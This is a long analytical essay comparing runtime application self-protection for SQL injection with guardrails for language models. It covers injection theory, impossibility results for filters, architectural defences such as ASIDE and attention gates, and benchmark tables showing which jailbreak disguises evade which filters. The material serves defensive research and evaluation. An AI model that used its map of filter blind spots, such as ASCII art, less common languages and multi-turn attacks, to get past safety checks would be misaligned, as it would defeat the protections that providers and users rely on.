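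Some of the published counts conflict. The apps listed for each country add up to 90, not 83. This discrepancy may be harmless, since the percentages for Indonesia and Korea imply samples of 19 and 8 apps instead of the listed 24 and 10, which would account for the difference. But Minn and colleagues report 46 vulnerable apps among the 80 with defences against virtual machines, and only 36 vulnerable apps in total. Two of the co-authors work for Promon, which identified the malware and sells a protector that the paper recommends without giving any test results for it.

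The study is reasonable evidence that many banking apps will run in an environment that an attacker controls, but it is not evidence about whether RASP on a server stops more than injection. Researchers, including Li and colleagues, have shown a related weakness on servers, where an attacker whose code runs in the same process as a RASP agent can disable it.

### Who writes the reports

Vendors wrote most of the public evidence on RASP in use, including some that looks like journalism. After Log4Shell, the trade publication Dark Reading ran Dabirsiaghi's *Log4Shell Makes the Case for Runtime Application Self-Protection*, which repeats passages from Contrast Security's own post and directs readers to the company. Contrast's *Detect and block run-time attacks on known and unknown code vulnerabilities* has a "hall of fame" of flaws whose exploits the product blocked before anyone had disclosed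 the flaws. The list includes Log4Shell, but its entry mentions only code execution, the part that the product stopped.

Vendors also contradict one another. Dynatrace claims that RASP slows applications down and doesn't protect against unanticipated attacks. It advertises a perfect score for its own product on an OWASP benchmark of injection attacks. But Dynatrace's *Runtime Application Protection* describes a product that fits Gartner's definition of RASP, because it uses an agent to observe a running application and block attacks on it. Waratek, which sells RASP, warns that "not all RASP solutions are created equal".

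The vendors' lists of covered attacks are no easier to compare. Dynatrace names four types: SQL injection, command injection, JNDI injection and server-side request forgery. Alibaba Cloud's *Learn about application protection* claims 23 types for Java programs and 11 for PHP programs. Each vendor decides what counts as a type, so Alibaba Cloud's 23 may not cover much more than Dynatrace's four. The gap between Java and PHP is more informative because the same company counted both. It is consistent with Li and colleagues' complaint that most security teams lack the resources to build RASP separately for every language they use.

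Independent practitioners have published much less. ramimac.me's *What happened to RASP?* (2024), a blog post on the market's history, describes a technology that "sputtered" after vendors pitched it as a replacement for the WAF. Poor sales mean that fewer organisations can report on RASP. They don't show that it misses attacks, since the cost and disruption that Meituan describes could equally have put buyers off.

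Even an honest operator would report blocked attacks more often than missed ones. When RASP blocks an attack, it creates an alert, which someone can count and publish. A missed attack leaves no alert, so the operator learns of it some other way or not at all, and a company that has suffered a breach has little reason to announce which product failed. Reports from use therefore include true positives but omit false negatives, and nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. Li and colleagues report that their system ran "stably for a year with 0 failures", which seems to mean that it didn't break the applications. A missed attack would not have changed that figure. Breach investigators could supply some of the missing numbers if they routinely recorded whether a RASP agent was running at the time and whether its operator had set it to block.

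## When an interception layer can recognise an attack, in theory

RASP is most dependable against SQL injection, mainly because that attack can be defined in almost the same way for every application. An agent that intercepts a database query can test the query against that definition. Few other attacks have one like it. Prompt injection and jailbreaks may have none, which would limit guardrails in a way that better engineering alone couldn't fix.

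### Injection as a change of structure

Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up an invoice by number. The application pastes whatever the customer types into an SQL query, so a customer who types 7 produces this:

```
SELECT total FROM invoices WHERE id = 7
```

The database parses the query before running it, dividing the text into a tree of parts according to SQL's grammar. Here the condition after WHERE is a single comparison: a column name, an equals sign and a value. If the customer types "7 OR 1=1" instead, the condition becomes two comparisons joined by OR. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every invoice in the table.

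In the lines below, square brackets enclose each comparison and round brackets enclose what the customer typed.

```
WHERE [ id = (7) ]
WHERE [ id = (7 ] OR [ 1 = 1 ])
```

In the top line, the customer's text fits inside the comparison as a single value. In the bottom line, the brackets cross because the customer's text starts inside one comparison and continues through another.

*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) based the first formal definition of a command injection attack on this difference. Each piece of user input must exactly match one complete branch of the tree, and the operator must allow that kind of branch. A query is an attack if it parses but some input fails this test. The number 7 is a complete branch, but "7 OR 1=1" fails because the smallest branch that holds all of it is the whole condition, which also includes the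 programmer's "id =".

The test has to apply to the finished query, because the same input can be harmless in one position and dangerous in another. For example, the database treats a command to delete a table as ordinary text if it sits between quotation marks. Filters that check the input alone tend to block some harmless inputs and miss some attacks. A ban on quotation marks blocks the surname O'Brien but lets "7 OR 1=1" through, since numbers in SQL don't need quotation marks. Su and Wassermann built SqlCheck, a program that parses each query before the database receives it. On their test data, it blocked no harmless queries, missed no attacks, and took about 3 milliseconds per query.

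Ray and Ligatti, in *Defining Code-injection Attacks* (2012), nevertheless showed that the definition can miss attacks and flag harmless input. A call to a database function forms a complete branch, so SqlCheck would let a customer supply one that the programmer never meant the database to run, unless the operator had ruled out function calls. A website might also take a file name and an extension from the user and join them with a dot inside one quoted string. SqlCheck would block this harmless request because each input is only part of a branch.

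Ray and Ligatti therefore stopped comparing the shapes of trees. Under their definition, outside input may only supply values that the database doesn't have to compute, such as numbers and quoted strings. Operators, function names, column names and comment marks are all code, and an injection has occurred if any of the code came from outside input.

| What the user supplies | Input must be a complete branch (2006) | Input must be a finished value (2012) |
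|---|---|---|
| The number 7 | Allowed | Allowed |
| "7 OR 1=1" | Attack | Attack |
| A call to a database function | Allowed, unless the operator rules it out | Attack |
| A file name and extension that the program joins | Attack | Allowed |
| The number of another customer's invoice | Allowed | Allowed |

### Marking outside data

Both definitions depend on where each character of the query came from, which the query itself does not show. Taint tracking, also called taint analysis, marks outside data and keeps the marks until the data reaches the sink, where the check uses them to identify which parts to test. SqlCheck put a pair of special characters around each input and removed them before passing the query on. Such characters can change how the application behaves, for instance if it checks the length of a name.

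Ray and Ligatti instead describe attaching a hidden mark to every input character. When the program copies a character, the mark is copied too, and at the sink the monitor checks whether any marked character serves as code. For a language with a suitable grammar, this check takes time proportional to the length of the query.

Placing the marks is harder than checking them. Someone has to list every source of outside data, including database entries that an attacker may have planted earlier, and decide whether text still belongs to the outsider once the program has altered it. For example, a course website might calculate the name of a discussion group's table from a student's number, which gives the student a harmless influence over the query's code. A monitor that carried marks through every calculation would flag this, but one that carried them only through copying would miss an attacker's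 function name that the program had converted to capitals.

Exact tracking is also slow. Ray and Ligatti cite earlier systems with overheads of many thousands of percent, and Sekar, in *An Efficient Black-box Technique for Defeating Web Application Attacks*, reports that taint tracking often adds more than 100% overhead. A product as light as Meituan's agent probably relies on an approximation, such as the token comparison that Lane described, and an approximation can miss attacks that the exact test would catch.

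Ray and Ligatti also prove that only a monitor inside the running program can detect injection exactly. Analysing the source code in advance isn't enough, because a dangerous line may run only if an earlier part of the program finishes, and no general method can determine whether it will. Observing inputs and outputs from outside isn't enough either. Two programs can turn the same input into the same query, but it counts as injection only if the program copies the customer's text rather than picking each character from a list that the programmer wrote.

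This does not prove that RASP must beat a WAF, because both programs would send the same dangerous query to the database. The better argument for RASP is that a WAF never receives the query.

### A well-formed request for someone else's invoice

Now suppose the customer types 8, the number of another customer's invoice. As with the clerk at the clinic, the query is well formed. It is also identical to the one the owner of invoice 8 would produce, so no test of the query's text can separate the two requests.

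The request is wrong only because it breaks a rule that customers may read their own invoices and nobody else's. To apply the rule, the agent would need to identify the column that records the owner, the customer who has logged in and the members of staff who are exempt. Neither SQL's grammar nor an application that doesn't check ownership contains this information.

The injection test avoids this problem because the application supplies the specification. Su and Wassermann assume that the fixed parts of a query express what the programmer wanted, and describe this as "taking the code as the specification". The assumption is reasonable for the structure of a query, but it doesn't help when the flaw is something the programmer left out. Even for injection, it has exceptions. The administration tool phpMyAdmin is designed to let people type their own database commands, and under Ray and Ligatti's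 definition every such command is an injection. They accept this because they regard malice as subjective and leave it out of the definition.

This helps explain RASP's mixed results on access control. Nearly every application needs file names from users to stay inside a particular folder, so a vendor can write that rule once for all its customers. That would explain how Contrast's product could catch most path traversal. The rule about invoices is specific to one shop, so a vendor could not reuse it for other customers.

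An agent can enforce such a rule if somebody writes it. Scull Pupo, Nicolay and Gonzalez Boix (2021) built a RASP tool for JavaScript that rewrites a program so that operations such as function calls first go through a checking routine. In their example, a component meant to rate password strength also sends each password to another server. A developer can prevent this with a short policy that bars calls to the function that makes web requests. Another policy limits the program to three such calls. The tool can also use taint tracking to mark outgoing secrets instead of incoming hostile data. If the developer marks the password as sensitive, the tool stops the program before the password reaches a function that would make it public.

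These policies run in the browser and control which functions a program may call, so they don't test how well interception protects records on a server. But the same approach could in principle work there. The shop's developer could write a policy that limits every query on the invoices table to the logged-in customer's invoices, with an exception for the accounts department. The agent could enforce this policy at the hook it already uses for SQL injection.

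The obstacle is that someone has to write and maintain a rule for each table. A developer who remembers to do that could often put the check in the application instead, although a central rule would still protect a page whose author forgot the check.

RASP's narrowness therefore comes largely from missing specifications rather than from a limit of interception itself. Missing hooks, as in the Jenkins attacks, are a separate cause, which a vendor can fix without knowing a customer's business.

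### A prompt has no grammar to check against

A comparable test for prompt injection would require knowing which text came from outside and what that text is allowed to do. The origin is often easier to establish. The recruitment software in David C's example loads the CV itself, so it can label all of it as the candidate's text.

Specifying what the text is allowed to do is much harder. SQL's grammar fixes where a value goes and what effect it can have there, but no such grammar exists for a CV read by a language model. The phrase "ten years of nursing experience" should raise the candidate's score, and a hidden line telling the model to approve the CV should not, yet both are English text in the same document and both take effect by changing what the model writes next.

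David C argues against treating prompt injection like SQL injection because a language model has no built-in distinction between commands and data for engineers to enforce. Developers can try to detect injections, train the model to prioritise its instructions, or label the data as data. David C sees all of these as ways of adding a distinction that the technology doesn't inherently make.

David C considers a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy, which programmers can't repair as they can an ordinary confused deputy. The safe assumption is that whoever wrote the CV has direct access to every tool the model can use. An organisation that can't accept the remaining risk may have to do without the model.

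David C presents this as a strong likelihood, not a proof. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to supply the proof. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and in a standard model the same word gets the same initial vector whether the developer or an outsider wrote it. Pant and colleagues consider how accurately anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text from such representations alone. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

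error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 if the two sets of representations are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.9, even the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time.

From this and two further steps, they conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee correct control. Control is correct, in their sense, if decisions such as whether to refuse or to call a tool depend only on the meaning of outside text, never on how someone has encoded it. But they prove the overlap only for the initial vectors and assume it for the later stages of processing, where a model also has the context of each word. The theorem gives no failure rate, and it does not apply to designs with a hard barrier inside the model or a separate program that authorises actions.

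Even a perfect detector of instructions would not be enough, because people often want a model to act on instructions in a document, as when they forward an email to an assistant and ask it to deal with it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a defence would then have to identify new instructions in the data and also decide whether the model should follow them. Like the rule about invoices, that decision depends on what a particular user wants, not on the form of the text.

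*Beyond guardrails* (2026), from the software company Red Hat, is similarly pessimistic about guardrails, but for different reasons. It compares them to WAFs, which can cover holes in an application that nobody can properly secure but are "at best a safety net used to detect known attack vectors". A filter has to be quick, so it usually runs on a smaller and weaker model than the one it protects. An attacker can exploit this gap by disguising an instruction so that the filter misses it but the main model still understands it. A filter as capable as the main model would narrow the gap, but it would make every prompt slower and more expensive.

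Guardrails sit where a WAF does, but the comparison understates how hard their task is. A WAF is limited mainly by being outside the application. RASP removes that limit by moving the check to the sink, where the finished query can be parsed. Moving a guardrail closer to the model helps less, because the model never produces a parsed prompt that separates instructions from data. Trained classifiers aren't limited to known attacks, however, so the comparison also understates one strength of guardrails.

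### Harm that depends on who is reading

Knowing where text came from helps less against jailbreaks, because the person who types a jailbreak is usually the user whose instructions the model is meant to follow. A filter has to judge the content instead, but the same words can be legitimate from one person and harmful from another. A nurse and a poisoner, for example, might both ask what dose of a common medicine is dangerous. Invoice 8 raised the same problem, but the shop can look up who owns an invoice, whereas a chatbot's provider has no record of what its users intend.

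Harm also depends on what the user already has. An answer that is harmless on its own can be the missing piece for someone who has collected the rest, perhaps from the same model in separate conversations. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that a filter that checks one exchange at a time can't account for this. They add that the danger varies, since a user who doesn't know how to combine the pieces gains little from them.

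Glukhov and colleagues also give two formal reasons why filters can't reliably judge text by its meaning. One applies to computer programs. Rice's theorem shows that no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour belongs to some category, such as harmful behaviour, so no filter can be right about every program that a model might receive or write. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but they point to the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem is hard on real computers too.

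The other argument covers outputs of limited length and makes three assumptions:

- The model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code that the user specifies.
- A forbidden text is still forbidden in code if the user can decode it.
- The filter has no information about which codes the user can read.

Any output at all might then be a forbidden text in disguise, so a consistent filter has to allow everything or nothing.

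The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the filter doesn't know the code. A filter that also receives the prompt may find the instructions for the code in it, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that their strict result doesn't cover filters that examine prompt and output together. The result also leaves open filters on prompts alone, methods that use the model's internal state, and systems that can only return answers someone has approved in advance. The argument also requires certainty, whereas a practical filter can go by what is likely, and a soup recipe rarely hides another message. The assumption about the model's abilities, however, has become easier to meet since 2023, because many models now have tools for running programs.

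*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) starts from computing power instead of meaning. Its main theorem is about prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there can be a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell from the innocent ones. The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, cryptographic problems that take a set amount of computing time to solve, however many machines work on them. Only the model has enough time to solve them, which makes the theorem an extreme version of Red Hat's point about small filter models.

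A companion theorem shows that an output filter can fail even when it has more computing time than the model. But the proof relies on a specially chosen model and standard of harm, and neither the model nor the filter has access to that standard. The result therefore applies better to advice whose harm can be known only from what happens later than to content that a provider has prohibited in writing and a person could recognise on sight.

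Both theorems prove that such a model can exist, but not that any model in use is like it. Ball and colleagues concede that the behaviour of the model in their main proof may be contrived, but they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have become real before. They cite a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that used a flaw once regarded as theoretical to steal more than $60 million. This precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the theorem, but it provides no estimate of how often real guardrails will fail.

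The main theorem also does not rule out filters that are as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues see little point in them, since one could use the filter in place of the model and would still have to make sure that the filter was safe. This dismissal seems too quick, because a company might reasonably pay for a second strong model to check its main one, so that an attacker would have to get past both. The theorem also does not rule out methods that use the model's internal state, and neither do the results of Glukhov and colleagues.

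These limits rule out a guarantee that a guardrail will stop every jailbreak, but it could still stop nearly all the ones people actually try. Ray and Ligatti similarly accept that analysing source code is useful against injection even though it can't be exact. However, engineers defending against SQL injection have an exact test to approximate, and nobody has written one for harmful text.

### Building the boundary into the model

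If models lack a boundary between instructions and data, developers could try to add one. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) does this where words enter the model. The application labels each token as instruction or data, and ASIDE rotates the vectors of the data tokens by 90 degrees, so the same word has one representation in an instruction and another in a CV. The researchers fine-tuned six open models with this change on ordinary tasks, with no attacks among the training examples.

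The test of ASIDE places a stray instruction either among the instructions or in the data. A model scores well if it carries out the stray instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. ASIDE raised the score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points over versions of the same models that had only text markers and a written explanation of which part was data. The average success rate of indirect injections also fell, from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of attacks but only from 45% to 36% on another.

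Zverev and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on one model's internal state, and it separated data tokens from instruction tokens perfectly, starting at the first layer. ASIDE therefore seems to remove the overlap that Pant and colleagues' proof depends on, at least early in processing. Injections still succeeded, so a model can have reliable information about where text came from and act on the text anyway.

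Newer designs intervene in attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens as it processes each new one. Attention has many parallel units, called heads. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each head learned gates that can turn down the influence of untrusted text. A head that mainly picks up instructions can then take very little from the CV, while other heads still use its content.

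The researchers tested the gates on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. A benchmark's fixed injections never succeeded against this model, even without a defence. The researchers also trained another model to write injections, rewarding it for success. The strongest attacker they produced succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model and 10% against the gated one. Attackers with full access to the model's internals still got through the gates, but needed roughly three times as much computing power to reach a 50% success rate.

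Shilov and colleagues also tried ASIDE on the same model. Zverev and colleagues had tested it only on single exchanges. The ASIDE version completed only 10% of the tasks that required tools on one benchmark and almost none on three others. Three researchers worked on both papers, so the comparison doesn't come from a rival group, but it isn't an independent test of the gates either.

Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, combine changes to the vectors with changes to attention. Their application labels each token as coming from the developer, the model itself, the user or an outside source, and a learned bias reduces the model's attention to outside text. They report attack success rates near zero on four collections of indirect injections, and resistance to attackers with full access. The claim about full access needs some caution, because a defence can look robust until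 somebody tries hard to break it. Shilov and colleagues found an attack that worked against their own gates in 50 rounds of automated attack development.

None of these designs separates instructions from data in a prompt as a parameterised query does in SQL. A database can compare a surname with its records without treating the surname as a command, but a model has to process the meaning of a CV to score it, and it processes the candidate's hidden line in the same way. The gates in Shilov and colleagues' design therefore never close completely. How much influence gets through depends on training, which provides no guarantee. All three designs also rely on the application to label text correctly.

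Completely separating instructions from data would still leave some attacks. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, hostile data can corrupt the details of an action even if the model follows no outside instruction. An assistant asked to pay a supplier's bill might copy a fraudster's account number from a forged document. It would be following the user's request, and the account number would be correctly formatted but wrong.

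### Two predictions about guardrails

If this account is right, guardrails should stop some attacks of each type and miss others of the same type. A defence with an exact test for one type of attack can stop nearly all attacks of that type and miss a neighbouring type entirely, as Fortify's product did with SQL injection and command injection. Guardrails have no exact test for prompt injection or jailbreaks, so trained classifiers and general models that apply a written policy should catch some attacks that their developers never anticipated and miss others that differ from the ones they catch only in wording, language or format. A guardrail that kept stopping nearly every indirect injection after attackers had adapted to it would count against this prediction.

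Checks on a model's actions should recover something like RASP's precision, but only where someone can write a policy for those actions. Suppose the recruitment software can send interview invitations. Its developer can require a recruiter's approval before any invitation goes out, and an ordinary program can enforce that without recognising the hidden line in the CV. The developer can't write a comparable rule for the score. If the hidden line turns a 4 into a 9, the result is still a valid score, and the only way to find the error is to assess the CV again.

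## Benchmarks that score guardrails by type of attack

On OpenMRS, the RASP product prevented injection and scored zero in the nine other OWASP categories. A comparable table for guardrails needs many filters, many kinds of attack and enough harmless text to count false alarms. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) has the fullest so far. The benchmark covers 33 filters from 17 developers and scores harmful content, jailbreaks and prompt injection separately. Few of its scores are zero, but some filters have gaps as wide as any in the RASP tests.

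Nineteen of the filters are specialised systems, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4. The other fourteen are general language models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers gave a short instruction to classify each text as harmful or not. None of the researchers is a guardrail vendor, whereas an earlier public index of 24 systems came from a vendor whose products led most of the index's categories.

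### Plainly harmful content

The prompt test contains 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 in each of 11 categories, and 300 harmless ones. The researchers wrote some of the harmful prompts, took others from existing collections and generated the rest with an uncensored language model. They left out borderline cases, so a filter only had to separate clearly harmful prompts from clearly harmless ones. A second test pairs most of the same prompts with generated responses.

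An early run showed how easily such a benchmark can mislead. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, detected about 97% of the harmful prompts and beat the other filters by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had generated many of those prompts, and the researchers suspected that Ministral was picking up that model's style. When they had a different model reword the generated prompts, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other filter's score changed much.

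In the final results, the leading filters detected about 93% to 96% of harmful text, with no statistically significant differences between the best specialised filters and the best general models. The table gives detection rates on prompts, in percent, for all 24 filters in this test and for four of them. Qwen3Guard scored highest among the specialised filters. Microsoft's service was tested only once, and the other filters five times.

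| Category of harm | Average of 24 filters | Qwen3Guard 8B | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI moderation | Microsoft text analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, fake credentials and spam | 65.7 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 47.2 | 21.0 |
| Hate speech | 73.3 | 85.0 | 64.4 | 76.0 | 90.0 |
| Scams and manipulation | 74.4 | 93.0 | 94.8 | 38.0 | 26.0 |
| Invasion of privacy | 76.1 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 46.2 | 13.0 |
| Self-harm | 77.6 | 91.0 | 66.6 | 87.4 | 90.0 |
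| Hacking and malware | 85.9 | 99.0 | 99.8 | 90.0 | 7.0 |
| Sexual content | 86.5 | 100.0 | 93.0 | 68.0 | 93.0 |
| Other illegal activities | 86.9 | 98.0 | 98.2 | 84.0 | 29.0 |
| Physical harm | 90.1 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 95.0 | 74.0 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 90.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 88.0 | 51.0 |
| Harm to minors | 90.6 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 88.0 |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

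On average, the filters detect most of the prompts in every category. The average is lowest for cheating and spam, perhaps because some developers don't count these requests as harmful. Microsoft's service comes closest to the RASP pattern. It detects 93% of sexual content but 7% of requests for help with hacking. These results suggest that it was built to recognise hateful, sexual and violent text and would have no rule for a politely worded question about breaking into someone's camera.

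Gaps that wide are unusual. Among 494 combinations of filter and category, across prompts and responses, Waibl and colleagues found 30 in which the filter's detection rate was at least 20 percentage points below its own overall rate. This count leaves out filters that are weak in nearly every category. Google's ShieldGemma detected only 18% of the harmful prompts, and no more than 4% in six of the 11 categories, but it has no "blind spot" by this definition because its overall rate is so low.

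GPT-5.2 detected only two-thirds of the self-harm prompts, but 95% of the self-harm cases when it also had a response to judge. This is understandable, since a message from someone planning an overdose may read as a plea for help, while a reply that lists lethal doses is plainly harmful.

### Jailbreaks by technique

For the jailbreak test, the researchers disguised each of 620 harmful and 100 harmless requests in nine ways. Eight of these use a single technique each, and the ninth draws on five techniques that use role play or psychological pressure, for a total of 13 techniques. A harmless request still counts as harmless when disguised.

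Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests that a filter flagged, followed by the percentage of harmless requests it flagged. The figures for the general models are medians across all fourteen. The other three columns show filters designed to detect jailbreaks or prompt injection.

| Disguise | General models | Lakera Guard | PIGuard | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | 91.4 / 2.1 | 75.0 / 58.0 | 79.5 / 79.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
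| Translation into a less common language | 80.2 / 0.0 | 83.2 / 20.2 | 16.6 / 8.1 | 0.9 / 0.0 |
| Request inside structured data | 96.2 / 43.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 52.9 / 37.0 |
| Letters drawn as ASCII art | 10.1 / 0.5 | 43.1 / 44.0 | 90.0 / 88.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Sensitive words broken up | 91.0 / 0.5 | 94.4 / 68.0 | 39.0 / 51.0 | 18.5 / 13.0 |
| Nonsense text at the end | 90.8 / 0.0 | 92.4 / 8.0 | 48.5 / 44.0 | 10.3 / 4.0 |
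| Role play and psychological pressure | 85.9 / 16.8 | 99.2 / 94.0 | 91.3 / 94.0 | 68.9 / 62.0 |
| Request after harmless questions | 91.7 / 0.5 | 92.6 / 41.0 | 5.6 / 1.0 | 2.4 / 0.0 |
| Request among harmless questions | 89.4 / 1.0 | 91.6 / 49.0 | 6.5 / 5.0 | 2.9 / 0.0 |

PIGuard flagged encoded requests about equally often whether they were harmful or not, so it was detecting the encoding rather than the harm. It treated ASCII art, structured data and role play the same way. Whether these alarms are mistakes depends on the application. A bank's customer-service bot has little reason to accept questions in Morse code, but people often paste structured data into a general assistant or ask it to play a part. Sureda Riera and colleagues' test of firewalls raised a similar problem, because it counted an alarm as false when the attack would have failed.

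The general models come much closer to classifying the request itself. Their median detection rate was at least 80% for eight of the nine disguises, with few false positives except on structured data and role play. They detected only a tenth of the requests in the ninth, ASCII art. This gap may matter less than it seems. The benchmark doesn't send the prompts to a target model, so it doesn't test whether the model could read them, and a jailbreak that the model can't read is unlikely to do any harm.

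Meta's Prompt Guard 2 most resembles RASP in its coverage. It detected 69% of the harmful role-play prompts and about half of those in structured data, but almost none in five of the other forms. Fortify's RASP product similarly flagged every SQL injection and no command injections. Unlike Fortify's result, Prompt Guard 2's role-play score is weak evidence that it detects harm, because it also flagged 62% of the harmless requests in that form.

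The researchers also used three other sets of jailbreaks. General models had a higher median detection rate than the five dedicated detectors on three of the four sets. On the remaining set, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, the median was 92% for the dedicated detectors and 73% for the general models. Prompts like these have been public for years and may resemble the detectors' training data. On average across the sets, GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones. Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts.

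The newest general models in the test date from February and March 2026. Later ones may not detect more attacks. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models. The newer or larger model flagged fewer harmless prompts in five pairs, but it detected clearly more attacks in only one.

### Prompts optimised against a model, and longer conversations

Waibl and colleagues left out attacks spread over several messages, attacks on agents that use tools, and prompts optimised automatically against a particular model. They excluded optimised prompts because including them would make a filter's score depend partly on which model the attacker had targeted. That is a fair reason when comparing filters on equal terms, but it means that a good score is little evidence of how well a filter would work against an attacker who adapts to it.

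Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, included optimised prompts and conversations. The target was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta. Their own filter, SelfGrader, asks a language model to grade each prompt from 0 to 100, once for how malicious it is and once for how benign. It doesn't wait for a written answer. Instead, it takes the probabilities that the model gives to each number and averages them into a grade, then combines the two grades as

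score = ½ × malicious + ½ × (100 − benign)

and blocks the prompt if the score is above 50.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that each filter let through when it checked the prompt alone, so lower is better. GCG and AutoDAN are automated methods that optimise a prompt against the target model.

| Attack | Llama Guard | WildGuard | GuardReasoner | Prompt Guard | SelfGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
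| Manual: jailbreaks shared online | 56.2 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Optimised: GCG | 38.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Optimised: AutoDAN | 47.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 42.0 | 0.0 |
| Implicit: request split into pieces | 84.0 | 50.0 | 36.0 | 94.0 | 0.0 |
| Implicit: request in Bengali | 95.2 | 80.6 | 34.3 | 100.0 | 11.8 |
| Multi-turn: ActorAttack | 99.8 | 96.2 | 72.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

WildGuard and GuardReasoner stopped nearly all of the manual and optimised attacks but a much smaller share of the implicit and multi-turn ones. The attackers had designed the optimised attacks to break Llama 3, not to get past the filter. The guardrails would probably stop fewer of these attacks if the attackers had also targeted the filter.

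The split also fits the prediction that guardrails would miss attacks that differ from familiar ones mainly in language or format. WildGuard let through four-fifths of the requests in Bengali, although they had the same meaning as their English originals.

SelfGrader's own results need more caution because its developers ran the comparison. The developers report that another filter, QGuard, stopped every attack in the table but also blocked nearly all the harmless prompts.

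The multi-turn row is the least reliable. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review and test of jailbreak guardrails, used the same attack, ActorAttack, and the same target model, but found that 99.5% of the prompts got past Prompt Guard, compared with none in the table above. The results may differ because the two groups gave the filter different amounts of the conversation at once. Prompt Guard's two results for every other attack in the table agree closely, so its coverage of multi-turn attacks may depend more on how a developer connects it than on the filter itself.

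Wang and colleagues also tried X-Teaming, in which several cooperating AI agents plan a conversation and revise it as they go. These attacks succeeded 91% of the time against Llama 3 with no guardrail. GradientCuff, which analyses the target model's internal calculations, reduced the success rate to 64%. With every other guardrail in the test, at least 85% of the attacks succeeded.

### Reading the response as well as the prompt

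Wang and colleagues tested three of the guardrails in two versions, one that reads only the prompt and one that also reads the model's response. The versions that read the response appeared to do much better. Averaged over nine attacks, the share of attempts that got through fell from 70% to 23% for Llama Guard, from 35% to 16% for WildGuard, and from 28% to 14% for GuardReasoner.

Most of that improvement comes from how the researchers counted. When a filter checks the response, an attack counts as getting through only if the response is harmful, and Llama 3 refused most of the requests on its own. The success rate of the whole attack, which accounts for the model's refusals in both versions, hardly changed.

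| Guardrail | Attacks that succeeded, prompt only | Attacks that succeeded, prompt and response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | – |
| Llama Guard | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| GuardReasoner | 13.5% | 14.1% |

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, seem to have counted harmless refusals as passes. They report that 86.5% of manual jailbreaks got past the version of WildGuard that reads responses, while Wang and colleagues report 2.0%. Yet the two groups report almost the same success rate for these attacks, at 2.1% and 2.0%. Comparing pass rates between papers therefore requires checking how each one counted refusals.

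Reading the response did reduce false alarms. On a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, WildGuard flagged more than 10% when it read only the prompt and less than 5% when it also read the response. For example, a question about the fastest way to kill something growing in the garden looks less alarming beside an answer about weeds. However, the filter can't finish its check until the model has finished writing, which adds delay.

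So for these three guardrails, the extra text improved precision more than coverage. RASP also gains precision by checking later, but it can test the finished query exactly, while a guardrail that checks the response only has more text to judge.

### Prompt injection and the question a filter asks

General models did better than most dedicated detectors on jailbreaks, but some dedicated detectors caught more prompt injections. In Waibl and colleagues' test, PIGuard detected 92.1% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and Lakera Guard detected 95.6% with a false-positive rate of 14.4%. The best general model detected 69.2%.

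The researchers asked the general models whether a text was harmful, which explains much of this. A model that answers "not harmful" to "Approve this CV for interview" is correct, but the benchmark counts a miss. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that an instruction about injection might narrow the gap.

The results on the test's two collections of injections support this explanation. Many of the injections in the collection from the company deepset are requests for something innocuous, and the general models detected between 5% and 50% of that collection, compared with between 62% and 96% of the other, called Malignant. However, two of the dedicated detectors also did badly on deepset's collection, although neither was asked about harm. LLM Guard detected 40% of the injections and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 only 23%. The wording of the question therefore can't be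 the whole explanation. Deepset's collection also mixes English with German, which may be another reason for the low detection rates.

Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in guardrails that use language models to stop jailbreaks. They tested 203 injections and called the guardrails' ability to catch them "modest at best". The injections didn't take over the guardrails, which kept checking for harmful content as their developers intended. But the 203 samples also came from deepset's collection, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

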